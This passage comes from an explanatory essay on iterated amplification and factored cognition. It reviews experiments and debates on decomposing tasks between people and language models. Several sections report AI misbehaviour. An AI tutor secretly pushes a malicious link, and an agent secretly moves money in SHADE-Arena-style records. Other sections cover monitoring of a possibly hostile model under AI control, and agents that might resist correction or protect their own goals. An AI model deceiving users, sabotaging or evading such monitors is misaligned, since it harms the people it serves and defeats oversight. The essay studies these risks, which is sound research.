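so the copies could try all 451 values of n and find that n = 288 and x = 204. The general solution is harder to find, though easy to check once someone has it. One version uses the continued fraction for √2, whose successive approximations include 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. In each of these, the top number is 2n + 1 and the bottom number is 2x, so 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204 again.

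Later mathematicians have proved nearly all of Ramanujan's claims, so explicit steps are enough to verify them. The objection is that such steps may not reproduce the intuition that led him to them. This is a practical version of Christiano's random rule, in which one brain contains something useful that short exchanges can't extract.

A reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that Ramanujan's thinking was not wholly unlike that of other brilliant mathematicians, so if you can imitate today's best, you should be able to imitate him. This is reasonable, but the objection is about abilities that the chosen person lacks, such as those of an AI theorem-prover that has developed its own intuition. A tree of Ramanujans would have his intuition from the start, so nobody would need to split it up.

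Another commenter suggested that the tree could study such a program, work out why it succeeds and reason in the same way. This might be possible, but the commenter saw no reason to expect it to be quick. Christiano had assumed that a tree needs only a modest multiple of a program's computing budget to understand what the program knows. Untangling an opaque algorithm could require new theory, and the work required could grow much faster than the program does. The tree could also generate huge numbers of guesses and check each one, but such a powerful search has its own dangers.

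### From forty puzzles to millions of nodes

Ought's volunteers were strangers with little practice and no agreed method. During the relay they began to develop one, using labels and crossed-out text to show later players what to skip. Copies of one person, as in HCH, could start with a long manual of such conventions and revise it over many rounds. Four solved problems out of 40 is therefore not a reliable estimate of what HCH could do.

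Adding more people doesn't remove some of the difficulties, though. Suppose a turn lasts ten minutes and a player needs r minutes to catch up. Only 10 − r minutes remain for new work, so the relay needs 10/(10 − r) times as many turns as it would if catching up took no time. That is twice as many if r is 5 and ten times as many if r is 9. If r is 10, nobody makes progress, however many players there are. Longer turns would help, and so would smaller tasks if someone could create them in the time available. A player's report of spending the whole turn reading is therefore more worrying than the low number of solutions.

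We also can't learn much from the results about the obstacle Christiano found most interesting. Ought limited people's time and what they could see, but it didn't ask them to work with concepts that no one could learn in a day. Anyone can read a film review in a few minutes, and a single player could have solved most of the programming problems in an hour or so. A closer test would give people who don't know calculus a question about relativity and measure whether their answers keep improving as the tree gets deeper.

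## Splitting tasks with language models, and between models and people

People did all the work in Ought's experiments, but in iterated amplification a model does most of it. In 2021, OpenAI tried this on summarising whole novels, a task whose results no program can grade well. Christiano and Jan Leike managed the team.

### Summarising a novel from the bottom up

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then merged the summaries 10 to 13 at a time into new ones, repeating this until a single summary of the book remained. Most books took three rounds of merging.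 To help the story flow, the model was also given as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit.

People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the model learned to write summaries that they were predicted to prefer, as in RLHF. Comparing two summaries took about a third as long as writing one. After the first 10,000 to 20,000 written summaries, more comparisons also improved the model much more than more written summaries did.

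When people judged an upper-level summary, they read the summaries below it instead of the book. This is an amplification step, because the model's earlier work lets a person judge a much longer stretch of text than they have time to read. Wu and colleagues estimated that having people read entire books would cost over 50 times as much per data point.

The project was simpler than full iterated amplification in two ways. A fixed program split the task, so neither people nor the model had to work out how to divide it. The team also never distilled the tree into one model that reads a book and writes its summary. That would have required a much larger context and wouldn't have saved much computation, since most of the work is at the bottom of the tree.

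For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 of the most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes scored 5 or 6 too, but on average they were clearly better than the model's.

A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages of each book, and on merging their summaries, did about as well on whole books as a model trained on every part of the tree. So people may need to supervise only a small part of the work. But it is worrying that feedback on the higher levels brought no visible benefit, and that the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

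One possible reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that whenever the model changes, the summaries it has to merge change too, so it gets inputs unlike those it trained on. The target also kept changing in the 2018 experiments, but there a hand-written program combined the answers correctly every time.

### Where the story got lost

The finished summaries often read like lists of events. People rated them well below the summaries from any single step, because errors from every level end up in the final text. The training did little to prevent this because raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received, so a faithful summary of an incorrect lower-level summary still counted as good. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to check the book when something looked confusing, but this would have complicated the work, and their models couldn't read enough text at once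 to do the same.

Some errors came from splitting the book into parts. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. In a mystery novel, the summary of an early chapter may leave out a detail that becomes important only at the end. The problem is worse when the evidence is spread thinly. If two characters slowly come to resent each other over 30 chapters, each sign of it may be too small to include in a chapter summary, and the final summary then misses the book's main theme.

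To test separately how much the last step can lose, Wu and colleagues gave the summaries to another model and asked it questions about the books. Its answers scored 21.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct wording when it read the summaries from one level below the top, and 18.5 when it read only the final summary. The lower level is longer and so contains more detail, but a node higher up can't recover detail that the summaries it reads leave out.

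A more flexible tree could avoid some of these errors. For example, a node that comes across an unfamiliar character could ask another node what the earlier chapters say about them. This would help with the dance, where the missing fact is in one place. It is less likely to help with the resentment, because no node has a reason to ask about it.

### Getting an answer and checking an answer

Decomposition can make a system more capable and easier to check, and in the book project it did both. It let a model that could read only a few pages at a time summarize a whole novel. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) points out that a reader can also trace an event in the summary through the tree of summaries to the place in the book where it happens.

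Splitting a task can help a model solve it without helping people check the work, and the reverse is also possible. A system might solve a problem by splitting it into a million pieces, even though nobody could tell whether any piece was right. Splitting might also make a model slower and no more accurate, but let a person see where it went wrong. Iterated amplification needs both benefits, because the next model learns to imitate the team's answers whether they are right or wrong.

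Checking was also only partly successful in the book project. A person can catch an invented event by tracing it down the tree, but they can only notice something missing from the summary, such as the resentment, if they read the book or already know the story.

Ought's later work was mainly about checking. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for building AI systems from steps that people understand, and for judging the steps as well as the results. Reppert and colleagues at Ought then tested a way of doing this in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). A developer looks through a record of everything a language-model program did, finds the step that failed, and improves it, often by splitting it further. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a medical trial, and from 38% to 69% on questions about research papers in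 language processing. Checking made the system more capable here, but the developers could tell which answers were wrong, so they knew where to look for a faulty step.

### Models that call themselves

In most later work, the model decides how to split the task while it is running. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long input outside the model, which can examine it by writing small programs. The model might search the text for a name, extract the sections that mention it, and call itself on each one. This is close to Ought's pointers, since the model can work with a text it never reads in full.

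With this method, models handled inputs more than ten times as long as their context windows. On four tasks with long inputs, GPT-5 did better with it than with several alternatives, at a similar cost. The median improvement was 26% over compaction, in which a model summarises what it has read to make room for more, 13% over the coding agent Claude Code, and 130% over CodeAct, in which a model acts by writing code. The CodeAct version could also call other models, so being able to hand out subtasks is probably not enough, and much depends on how the model finds and passes on the right material.

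Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way. The trained model beat the original by a median of 28% and came close to plain GPT-5 on three of the tasks. So a model can learn to decompose tasks better. The book project did not include training in decomposition.

The recursive models that Yang and colleagues studied are stricter, since each call sees only its own subtask. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the unfinished calls as a stack of frames, with the model reading only the top one. A frame is thus much like a node in weak HCH, with a model in place of Hugh.

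These results are evidence that decomposition makes models more capable, but they give little evidence about whether people can check the models' work. A system of this kind can keep a record of its calls, but the experiments measured the quality of the answers, not whether people could find mistakes in the record. The model also chose the splits because they worked, and they may not be the ones a person would find easiest to follow.

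### A million steps without a mistake

Errors that built up from step to step were a serious problem for the book summaries. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) showed that such errors can be almost eliminated when the steps are simple enough. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

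Each model call worked out one move. It received only the current position, the previous move and a description of the strategy. The system asked for the same move several times, threw out replies that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

Some arithmetic shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each call is right with probability p, errors are independent, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, which is the worst case. The right move then wins the vote with probability

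pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each call is right 99.8% of the time and there is no voting, a run of 1,048,575 moves will contain about 2,100 errors. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about 8 in a billion, and the chance of any error in the run to below 1%.

This result answers one objection to deep trees, by showing that small errors need not ruin the final answer if they are rare and independent. But the puzzle was unusually suitable. People have known how to solve it for over a century, the prompt included the method, and every move depends only on a short description of the position. The model never had to decide how to split the problem, as it would with a question about transit policy. Voting also doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, because the wrong answer then gets the most votes.

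The experiment is evidence about capability, specifically reliability. Its correctness was easy to confirm only because an ordinary program can check each move. No such program exists for most questions that people would put to HCH.

### Splitting work to watch a model that may be hostile

Sandoval and Rushing studied decomposition as a safeguard in *Factor(T,U): Factored Cognition Strengthens Monitoring of Untrusted AI* (2025). Their work is part of AI control, the study of how to use a capable model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. T is a trusted model, which is usually weaker, and U is a stronger one that might be hostile. T can monitor U, but it may not be able to understand U's work on a complex task.

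In Sandoval and Rushing's design, T splits the task and U does the pieces. This probably helps because a monitor can judge a small piece of work more easily than a large one, and because U has less freedom to arrange the whole so that something harmful fits into it. They found that monitoring became stronger, as their paper's title states.

This result bears more directly on checking than the others on models working without people. It also depends heavily on who splits the task. If U chose the pieces, it could choose ones that look harmless separately, but if T chooses them, T must understand the task well enough to divide it. A weak overseer may not understand it that well, and the factored cognition hypothesis is partly a bet that it usually will.

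### Giving people the uncertain parts

Two studies from 2026 put people back into the tree. In both, a model splits a question, answers the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. This is a sensible use of scarce human time if the model's confidence is a reliable sign of which parts it can answer correctly.

In the first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. People had to answer any subtask rated below 0.8 and could also correct the others. GPT-5-mini then combined the results into a final answer. Across the study, people had to answer 20% of the subtasks.

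Xu and colleagues tried this only on questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence had been lowest. For 122 of these, they compared the result with the majority answer of people working alone and of the model working alone. The table shows how many each got right.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | Model alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that take several searches to find | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
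| Understanding a long story | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Logic, language and other puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Detecting deception by an AI assistant | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Delegation worked best on factual questions. A typical one asks for a politician who joined a certain council in the year that two other events took place. Each fact can be looked up separately, people are good at searching, and the model can combine the results. Nearly half of the subtasks for these questions went to people, a larger share than for any other type of question.

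On stories, people did better with delegation than without it mainly because the model answered almost all of the subtasks itself. The final score only matched the model's score alone.

Delegation produced only one correct answer on the science questions, to an organic chemistry problem that is naturally solved one reaction at a time. Most of the others required several pieces of expert knowledge at once. On some, the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask, asked for no help and still reached the wrong answer. The comparison with people working alone probably exaggerates the harm from delegation, because the correct answer was always listed first and those people chose the first option unusually often on these questions.

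The table is weak evidence about how much delegation helps or hurts in general, because the numbers in every row are small, the participants weren't experts, and Xu and colleagues tested only one model and one way of splitting tasks. The complete failure on deception is harder to explain by chance, especially since Xu and colleagues could see what caused it.

### How the question disappeared

In the deception tasks, participants read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and decided whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while secretly trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this task into ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and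 payment checks. It was confident about all 14, so people answered none of them.

In both cases, the model split the topic of the conversation into subtasks, none of which covered whether the AI was doing anything suspicious. The answers about weeds may well have been correct, and no amount of checking or voting on them would have uncovered the link. A third type of deception task, in which an AI defended a false claim, went slightly better at first. The model did check the claim, but it had people look into sources and other possible motives instead of whether the AI was being deceptive.

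Similarly, in some of the logic puzzles, the model translated each character's statement into symbols but left out the step of working out which statements could be true together. That step was the only hard part, and the final call had to do it without help.

This failure is more basic than those in the book project, where the program at least always assigned a summary. In HCH, a helper who receives a question about weeds could not know that the real question is about deception, so only the node that splits the question can prevent this failure.

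Using the model's confidence to decide when to involve people made things worse. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so people received very little of the work on tasks where they might have noticed something the model missed. In the wider study, people working alone caught attempts to get a researcher's email address through friendly conversation, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links and code.

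Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask about the AI's behaviour, and requiring every split to include the step that decides the answer. The first change works only if someone recognises a deception task in advance. The second is a good rule, but a model can't follow it without knowing which step decides the answer.

### A higher average and fewer corrections

The second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), used a design that addressed some of these problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash stated the overall aim before splitting a question and explained why each subtask mattered. It answered each subtask several times and used how closely the answers agreed as its measure of confidence. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the others blank. If anything remained unresolved, it could split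 the question again. At the end, a person reviewed the combined answer.

The study was also much larger, with 3,957 questions on subjects such as deception, bias, unsafe plans and factual accuracy, and 416 participants across all its conditions. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

With the model's help, the groups' accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, and deception detection no longer collapsed. On SHADE-Arena, a set of records in which some agents carry out hidden harmful tasks, accuracy rose from about 61% to 72%, the same as Gemini's own score. The change in design is a plausible reason for the difference from the first study, but the model was also different, and the earlier test used only the questions its model found hardest.

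However, the average hides a serious drop in the groups' accuracy, from 36.2% to 21.8%, on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself. On questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points.

Out of every 1,000 questions, Gemini answered about 634 correctly and about 366 incorrectly. The groups corrected about 132 of its errors when working alone, but only about 80 with its help. They made up for this with about 72 more right answers on the questions Gemini got right. The assisted groups were better at answering questions overall but worse at the overseer's job of catching the model's mistakes.

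The loss matters even if people don't have the final say. A perfect selector would choose the right answer whenever either Gemini or the group had it. With unassisted groups it would be right 76.6% of the time, but with assisted groups only about 71%, because their answers had become so similar to Gemini's. Real selectors did much worse. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, helpers and confidence measures, and even the best selection rule for each was on average slightly worse than always using the better of the two sources.

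In one of the tasks, people had to decide whether a household robot should carry out a plan. With the model's help, the groups' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9% on unsafe plans but rose on safe ones. The help therefore made them more willing to approve plans of both kinds.

These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the changes. Shi and colleagues recruited people separately for each condition, and their records don't show random assignment. On two of the eight sets of questions, Gemini could search the web when it worked alone but not when it assisted people. The answers it suggested to people may therefore have differed from the ones Shi and colleagues used to classify each question as one Gemini got right or wrong.

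Still, a simple explanation for why people copied the model's errors is that they were mostly reading its answers. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. A list of filled-in steps can look like careful reasoning even if every step repeats the same opinion.

In one example, people chose the better of two replies to a writer worried about streaming. Gemini split the task into questions about which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and its answers favoured the second reply. All three people assisted by Gemini chose that reply, but the three working alone had chosen the first, as had the person from the original conversation.

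Splitting could also mislead people when the model could answer correctly. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the subtasks didn't show it. Each of the three assisted people started from a different filled-in fact about who the producer might be, and each reached a different wrong director. For one of them, the right name appeared in the first round but was rejected in a later one.

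This result has opposite implications for the two uses of decomposition. The combined system of people and model became slightly more accurate, while the people became a weaker check on the model. Training on the assisted answers could still produce a model that does well on average. But it would also teach the next model more of the current model's errors than training on unassisted people's answers would, and the next round would start from those errors.

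Repeating questions and taking a vote, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, would probably not fix this. Voting removes only inconsistent errors, and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, made consistent ones on the SHADE-Arena questions from the May study. When Shi and colleagues asked it each question five times, it gave the same answer every time on 62% of them, and how often its answers agreed was barely better than chance at predicting whether they were right.

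The kind of help people see may matter more than how the task is split. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, where the AI assistant also split up its task, seeing only its search results and quotations helped people where the assistant was right and did no harm where it was wrong. These people started with an advantage over the assistant. On the 280 sentences it was least sure about, unassisted people were right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. In the May study, people had no such advantage on the hardest questions, but the help also differed in an important way. A quotation can contradict the conclusion of the model that found it, so a person who reads it can reach a different one, whereas they can only accept or reject a filled-in answer.

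## Errors and manipulation inside the tree

When Gemini split up questions for people, the people often adopted its mistakes after reading a single list of filled-in answers. In a deep tree, each node relies on answers that were themselves built on other answers, so a mistake near the bottom can pass up through many levels. Most mistakes would be slips, such as a wrong sum, but a node might also read a message that manipulates it, or stop trying to help.

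### How small errors add up

Suppose every node asks three subquestions and the tree has five levels below the top. It then contains

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 nodes

If each node makes a mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 364 are right is 0.99³⁶⁴, or about 2.6%. Now suppose three copies work on each node's question and the majority answer goes up the tree. A node then fails only if at least two of its copies do, which has a probability of

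3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that every node is right rises to about 90%, in return for three times the work.

The first figure underestimates how reliable the final answer is, because a node that receives an absurd sum can ask again. The second overestimates it, because it assumes that the copies make different mistakes and that their right answers match. Voting worked in the Towers of Hanoi experiment partly because every position had a single right move.

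Errors can build up from one round of iterated amplification to the next, even though it never runs the whole tree. Suppose a team makes ten calls to a model that fails 1% of the time, and any one failure spoils the result. The team fails nearly 10% of the time, and so does a new model that imitates it perfectly. A team that makes ten calls to the new model fails 63% of the time, and the next team almost always fails.

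### Reliability amplification

Christiano described this problem in 2016, but he worried more about copies turning against the group than about wrong sums. He imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A tree with a million copies of him would probably include at least one with that urge. Reliability amplification is his name for combining several copies that are usually trustworthy into a group that is trustworthy more often.

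In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. Let ε be the chance that a copy is malicious. If ε is small, the group will hardly ever contain two malicious copies, so the case that matters is a single one, which has a probability of about 3ε. If that copy's proposal wins with probability r, the group fails with a probability of about

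3ε × r

Picking a proposal at random gives r = 1/3, which makes the group no better than one copy. If the honest copies recognise bad proposals well enough to lower r to 1/10, the failure rate falls to 0.3ε, and a group made of such groups can reduce it further.

Engineers use a similar trick to protect computers from faults, but it is harder to apply to decisions because a decision, unlike a sum, may have many right answers. Suppose a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and a copy picks among them at random. If copies with different good answers can't agree on one, voting may never get the error rate below 1%. Long plans are harder still, because the first step may make sense only to the copy that thought of it. If that copy fails later, the others can't finish the plan. The copies would have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

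They also need to be about equally capable. If two honest people and a malicious superintelligence discuss what to do, the superintelligence will probably get its way.

Even when it works, the discussion uses up time that the copies could have spent on the task, so the group becomes more reliable but less capable. Capability amplification has the opposite effect. Suppose one round of it adds 5 points of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while a round of voting costs 2 points and makes them ten times as rare. Doing both gains 3 points at no cost in reliability. If voting cost 6 points, doing both would lose a point, and the method would go backwards. In general, let Δ′ be the capability that amplification adds and R′ the factor by which it multiplies failures, and let Δ and R be what voting costs and the factor by which it reduces them. The method makes progress if

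Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Christiano found this condition plausible but far from certain. He wrote that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Voting can't remove a mistake that every copy makes, and it can make errors more likely. If a question misleads each copy 60% of the time, it misleads the majority of three copies 65% of the time. A commenter on Christiano's proposal made this point and wondered why a copy's failures should be independent of the question it gets.

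Errors often wouldn't be independent, and HCH is especially vulnerable to shared errors because all its copies are the same person at the same moment. An argument that convinces one copy of Hugh to sabotage the group will convince ten copies too. Christiano calls such an input an attack, though it needn't come from an enemy. It could be a threat or a strange philosophical argument that a copy comes across while looking through thousands of others.

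Security amplification is his name for the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Security here depends on how hard an attack is to find, so a system can have billions of weaknesses and still be secure in practice if nobody could find one in a reasonable time.

### Splitting an attack into harmless pieces

Christiano proposes splitting every input into pieces too simple to contain an attack. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has complexity k, and people can split every question of complexity k or more into pieces simpler than k. Each person then sees only safe pieces, so an attack on the group has to be more complex than k. A group made of such groups is even harder to attack. After enough rounds of this grouping, the simplest attack may be too complex for anyone to find.

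Complexity can't simply mean length here, because a short sentence might be dangerous. Christiano instead measures how unlikely a question is to come up. He imagines picking questions at random by any well-meaning method he likes. Half the time, he first picks a question in this way and then takes one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. If μ(Q) is the chance of ending up with question Q, its complexity is

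k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

For example, "When did it happen?" is a subquestion of both "Did this event cause the Great Depression?" and "Did this event result from the Spanish flu?" Many questions lead to it, so it is more likely to come up than any one of them, and therefore simpler. If every question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is certain to be simpler when more than 32 equally likely questions lead to it. In other words, someone who sees the subquestion must be unable to guess the original. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected somebody to find a better one.

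The splitting would use meta-execution, in which nodes handle an input through pointers without seeing all of it. Suppose Hugh breaks down whenever he reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". A separate copy of him can handle each word, while another copy learns only that somebody isn't doing activity #3. A copy might still produce the phrase while writing a subquestion, but if the copies vary their wording at random, an attacker can't rely on this.

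Misleading arguments are harder to deal with, because eventually someone has to judge whether the conclusion follows. The copies could judge this more abstractly, by asking whether #1 follows from #2 and #3. Christiano admitted that a bad argument might still look convincing, as might the evaluation of it, the evaluation of that evaluation and so on. He struggled to think of a plainly wrong argument like this and wasn't sure it would count as an attack. His view seems too optimistic, because most of the false claims that got through in Ought's film experiment relied on a missing premise that judges didn't notice when they looked at the argument one step at a time.

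Christiano later added a note that meta-execution can't provide security on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

### How little may one person see?

People could test whether an overseer is safe by showing them many inputs and looking for attacks. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people two million. He expected people who deliberately looked for dangerous questions to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by picking questions at random. It therefore seemed feasible to test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He was fairly comfortable relying on a set of that size (10⁸) to be safe, but very uncomfortable relying on a set of 10³⁰.

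These numbers allow very little text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words already gives 10⁸ possible two-word phrases. Ordinary English is more predictable than arbitrary combinations of words, so a set of 10⁸ entries could cover typical sentences of about ten words.

In March 2018, Christiano announced a *Prize for probable problems*, offering $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. William Saunders won $2,000 for explaining what this limit implies. Saunders calls a person who can spend 15 minutes or a day reading whatever seems relevant a high-bandwidth overseer. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only short messages from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else on through pointers. In principle, someone could write down this overseer's response to every possible message and replace the person with a table. Anyone who doesn't believe that many copies of a table could solve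 a problem together shouldn't expect low-bandwidth overseers to solve it either.

Saunders thought people could easily become overconfident by mixing up the high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth versions. Iterated amplification sounds plausible when one imagines a sensible person reading a whole problem, but nobody does that in the low-bandwidth version, which Christiano considered most likely to work. Ought's experiments gave people ten minutes and a full page of notes, so they provide little evidence about the low-bandwidth version.

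Limiting what each overseer sees will sacrifice some abilities. A person who knows French can translate a sentence by reading it, but can't explain everything they know about French. If nobody may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the system may only be able to suggest looking words up in a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss, provided that the limited overseers could still become arbitrarily capable together and learn to use outside information such as dictionaries or human translators.

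Christiano had a little evidence that this might work for images, from three rounds of a game between two debaters. One debater might say that a picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and that an ear is pointy because two lines meet at 60 degrees. The debaters continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge can check. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily, which suggested that a tree could recognise the cat too. But both debaters could see the whole picture, which nobody in a low-bandwidth tree can do.

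### Why Christiano expects errors to shrink

Voting and splitting won't catch every error, so Christiano also needs a reason to think the remaining errors won't grow over many rounds. His argument concerns corrigible agents, which are disposed to keep their users informed and in control and to help correct mistakes, including their own.

*Corrigibility*, a June 2017 essay by Paul Christiano, argues that an agent usually prefers to build other agents that share its own preferences. If it has a slightly distorted idea of what its user wants, its successors will inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the user's preferences. It may not know exactly what these are, but it knows that the user would want the next agent to understand them better.

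Suppose every round adds one unit of error. Without correction, 20 rounds add up to 20 units. If each agent helps remove half of the error it inherits, the totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never reaching 2. Christiano compares the first case to walking along a balance beam and the second to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead you back to the path. He says corrigible agents lie in a "broad basin of attraction", so designers only have to get an agent into this basin and don't have to specify human values exactly.

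The calculation assumes that an agent still wants its errors corrected. If one round produces an agent that wants to protect its own goals, that agent will pass those goals on instead.

Christiano expects the basin to be broad because the relevant facts about people are easy to predict. An agent doesn't need a deep understanding of its user to know that the user doesn't want it to lie, or wants it to turn off when they press the off switch. He also thinks it is much easier to judge whether a plan deceives someone than to come up with a good deception, so smarter agents should get better at this. He doesn't think the argument works for an agent that cooperates only because it believes it shares the user's long-term goals. If its goals turned out to differ slightly from the user's, that agent would have a reason to resist correction.

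However, nobody has a precise definition of corrigibility. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argued that the strong version makes no sense without a full understanding of human values, and that such an understanding would make corrigibility unnecessary. Christiano agreed in the comments that nobody had defined the concept precisely or found a training method that would ensure it. Elsewhere he gave about a 50% chance that there is a clean concept that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

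Commenting on the prize, cousin_it asked why even the first round would preserve alignment in extreme situations, which are hard to test and which powerful AI is likely to create. Christiano answered that corrigibility would have to be easy enough to learn, and that other techniques would have to prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar situations. He suspected both were possible but wasn't confident about either. Yudkowsky similarly worried that an agent might follow a simple principle harmlessly while weak, then reinterpret it in some extreme way once smarter. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, rather than be a rule the agent stops to reconsider.

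An agent that wants its successors to be corrigible must also be able to tell whether they are. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a chain in which each AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one. It measures strength in Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points. In its numerical examples, the chain succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and less often with larger gaps. These figures come from models of oversight, not a real series of AI systems, but they suggest that good intentions at every step aren't enough.

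In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, from March 2026, the researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the idea of a corrigible agent but calls iterated amplification a dead end as a way to build one. He finds something like corrigibility in human pride. Someone who admires an honest person usually won't trick that person into thinking they are honest too, even if they are sure they could get away with it, because they would feel ashamed as soon as they imagined their hero's reaction to the plan. This suggests that a capable mind can care about what someone would think of a plan now, and not just about getting that person's approval later. Byrnes didn't know whether anyone could turn this into a safe AI. The imagined judge might differ from the real person, and might not understand the plans it has to judge.

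### Aligned parts and imperfect copies

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a tree of good people may not be good as a whole, which is a version of the Chinese-room worry. He set out his case in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published with Christiano's replies. He adds that letting the people in the tree depart from their instructions wouldn't help, because they wouldn't understand the whole computation well enough to know when to do it.

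Christiano agreed that alignment isn't automatic, and replied that people have to combine the copies without introducing harmful kinds of optimisation. This is easy to get wrong. Suppose one node asks "What does the user want?" and another asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Together, these innocent-sounding questions make the tree optimise for a guess about the user's values, even where the guess is wrong. Christiano suggests asking instead, "Given that this is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" A sensible answer might then be to check with the user first.

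He admitted that good sense is not enough to avoid such mistakes. A person also needs to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, which he considered an important open problem in theory.

The copies will also be imperfect. Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid many of the usual dangers, because the copy would do only what the person would do. His example of what could otherwise go wrong was a program that solves a Rubik's cube but also uses the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Testing that the program solves the cube is easy, but testing that it does nothing else is much harder. A copy exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably be fine, but one that people merely can't tell apart from a human might do anything they can't detect.

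Yudkowsky also doubted that exact imitation is practical. Writing a Go program that plays exactly like a particular master is harder than writing one that beats him. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly might therefore be more capable than the person, and dangerous before anyone used it to build the tree.

Christiano did not need the copies to be exact. They could make many mistakes as long as they didn't start optimising for something harmful, much as an employee can be incompetent without being a saboteur. To ensure this, he relied on a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning, and on training methods that prevent the worst failures. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

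### What a person loses by seeing only pieces

Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, which won half of the prize money, argues that security amplification may destroy what it is meant to protect. Being helpful involves interpreting a request, imagining what the user would object to and weighing these against each other. People do much of this by intuition and can't explain how, just as they can't explain how they translate. If these intuitions only work when people see the whole situation, an overseer who sees ten words at a time can't use them. Dai expected such an overseer to be too literal and often miss that a request was ambiguous.

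Dai asked Christiano how a tree would interpret an ambiguous sentence, which said that "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" could sit still for only a few seconds at a time. It could be about a few particular children, or it could mean that the undisciplined ones were generally restless. In Christiano's sketch, the tree split the sentence in two, listed possible meanings for each half and looked for plausible combinations. This led to the first reading. He thought the tree might find the second only with a very large database search or by deliberately looking for meanings the writer might have confused.

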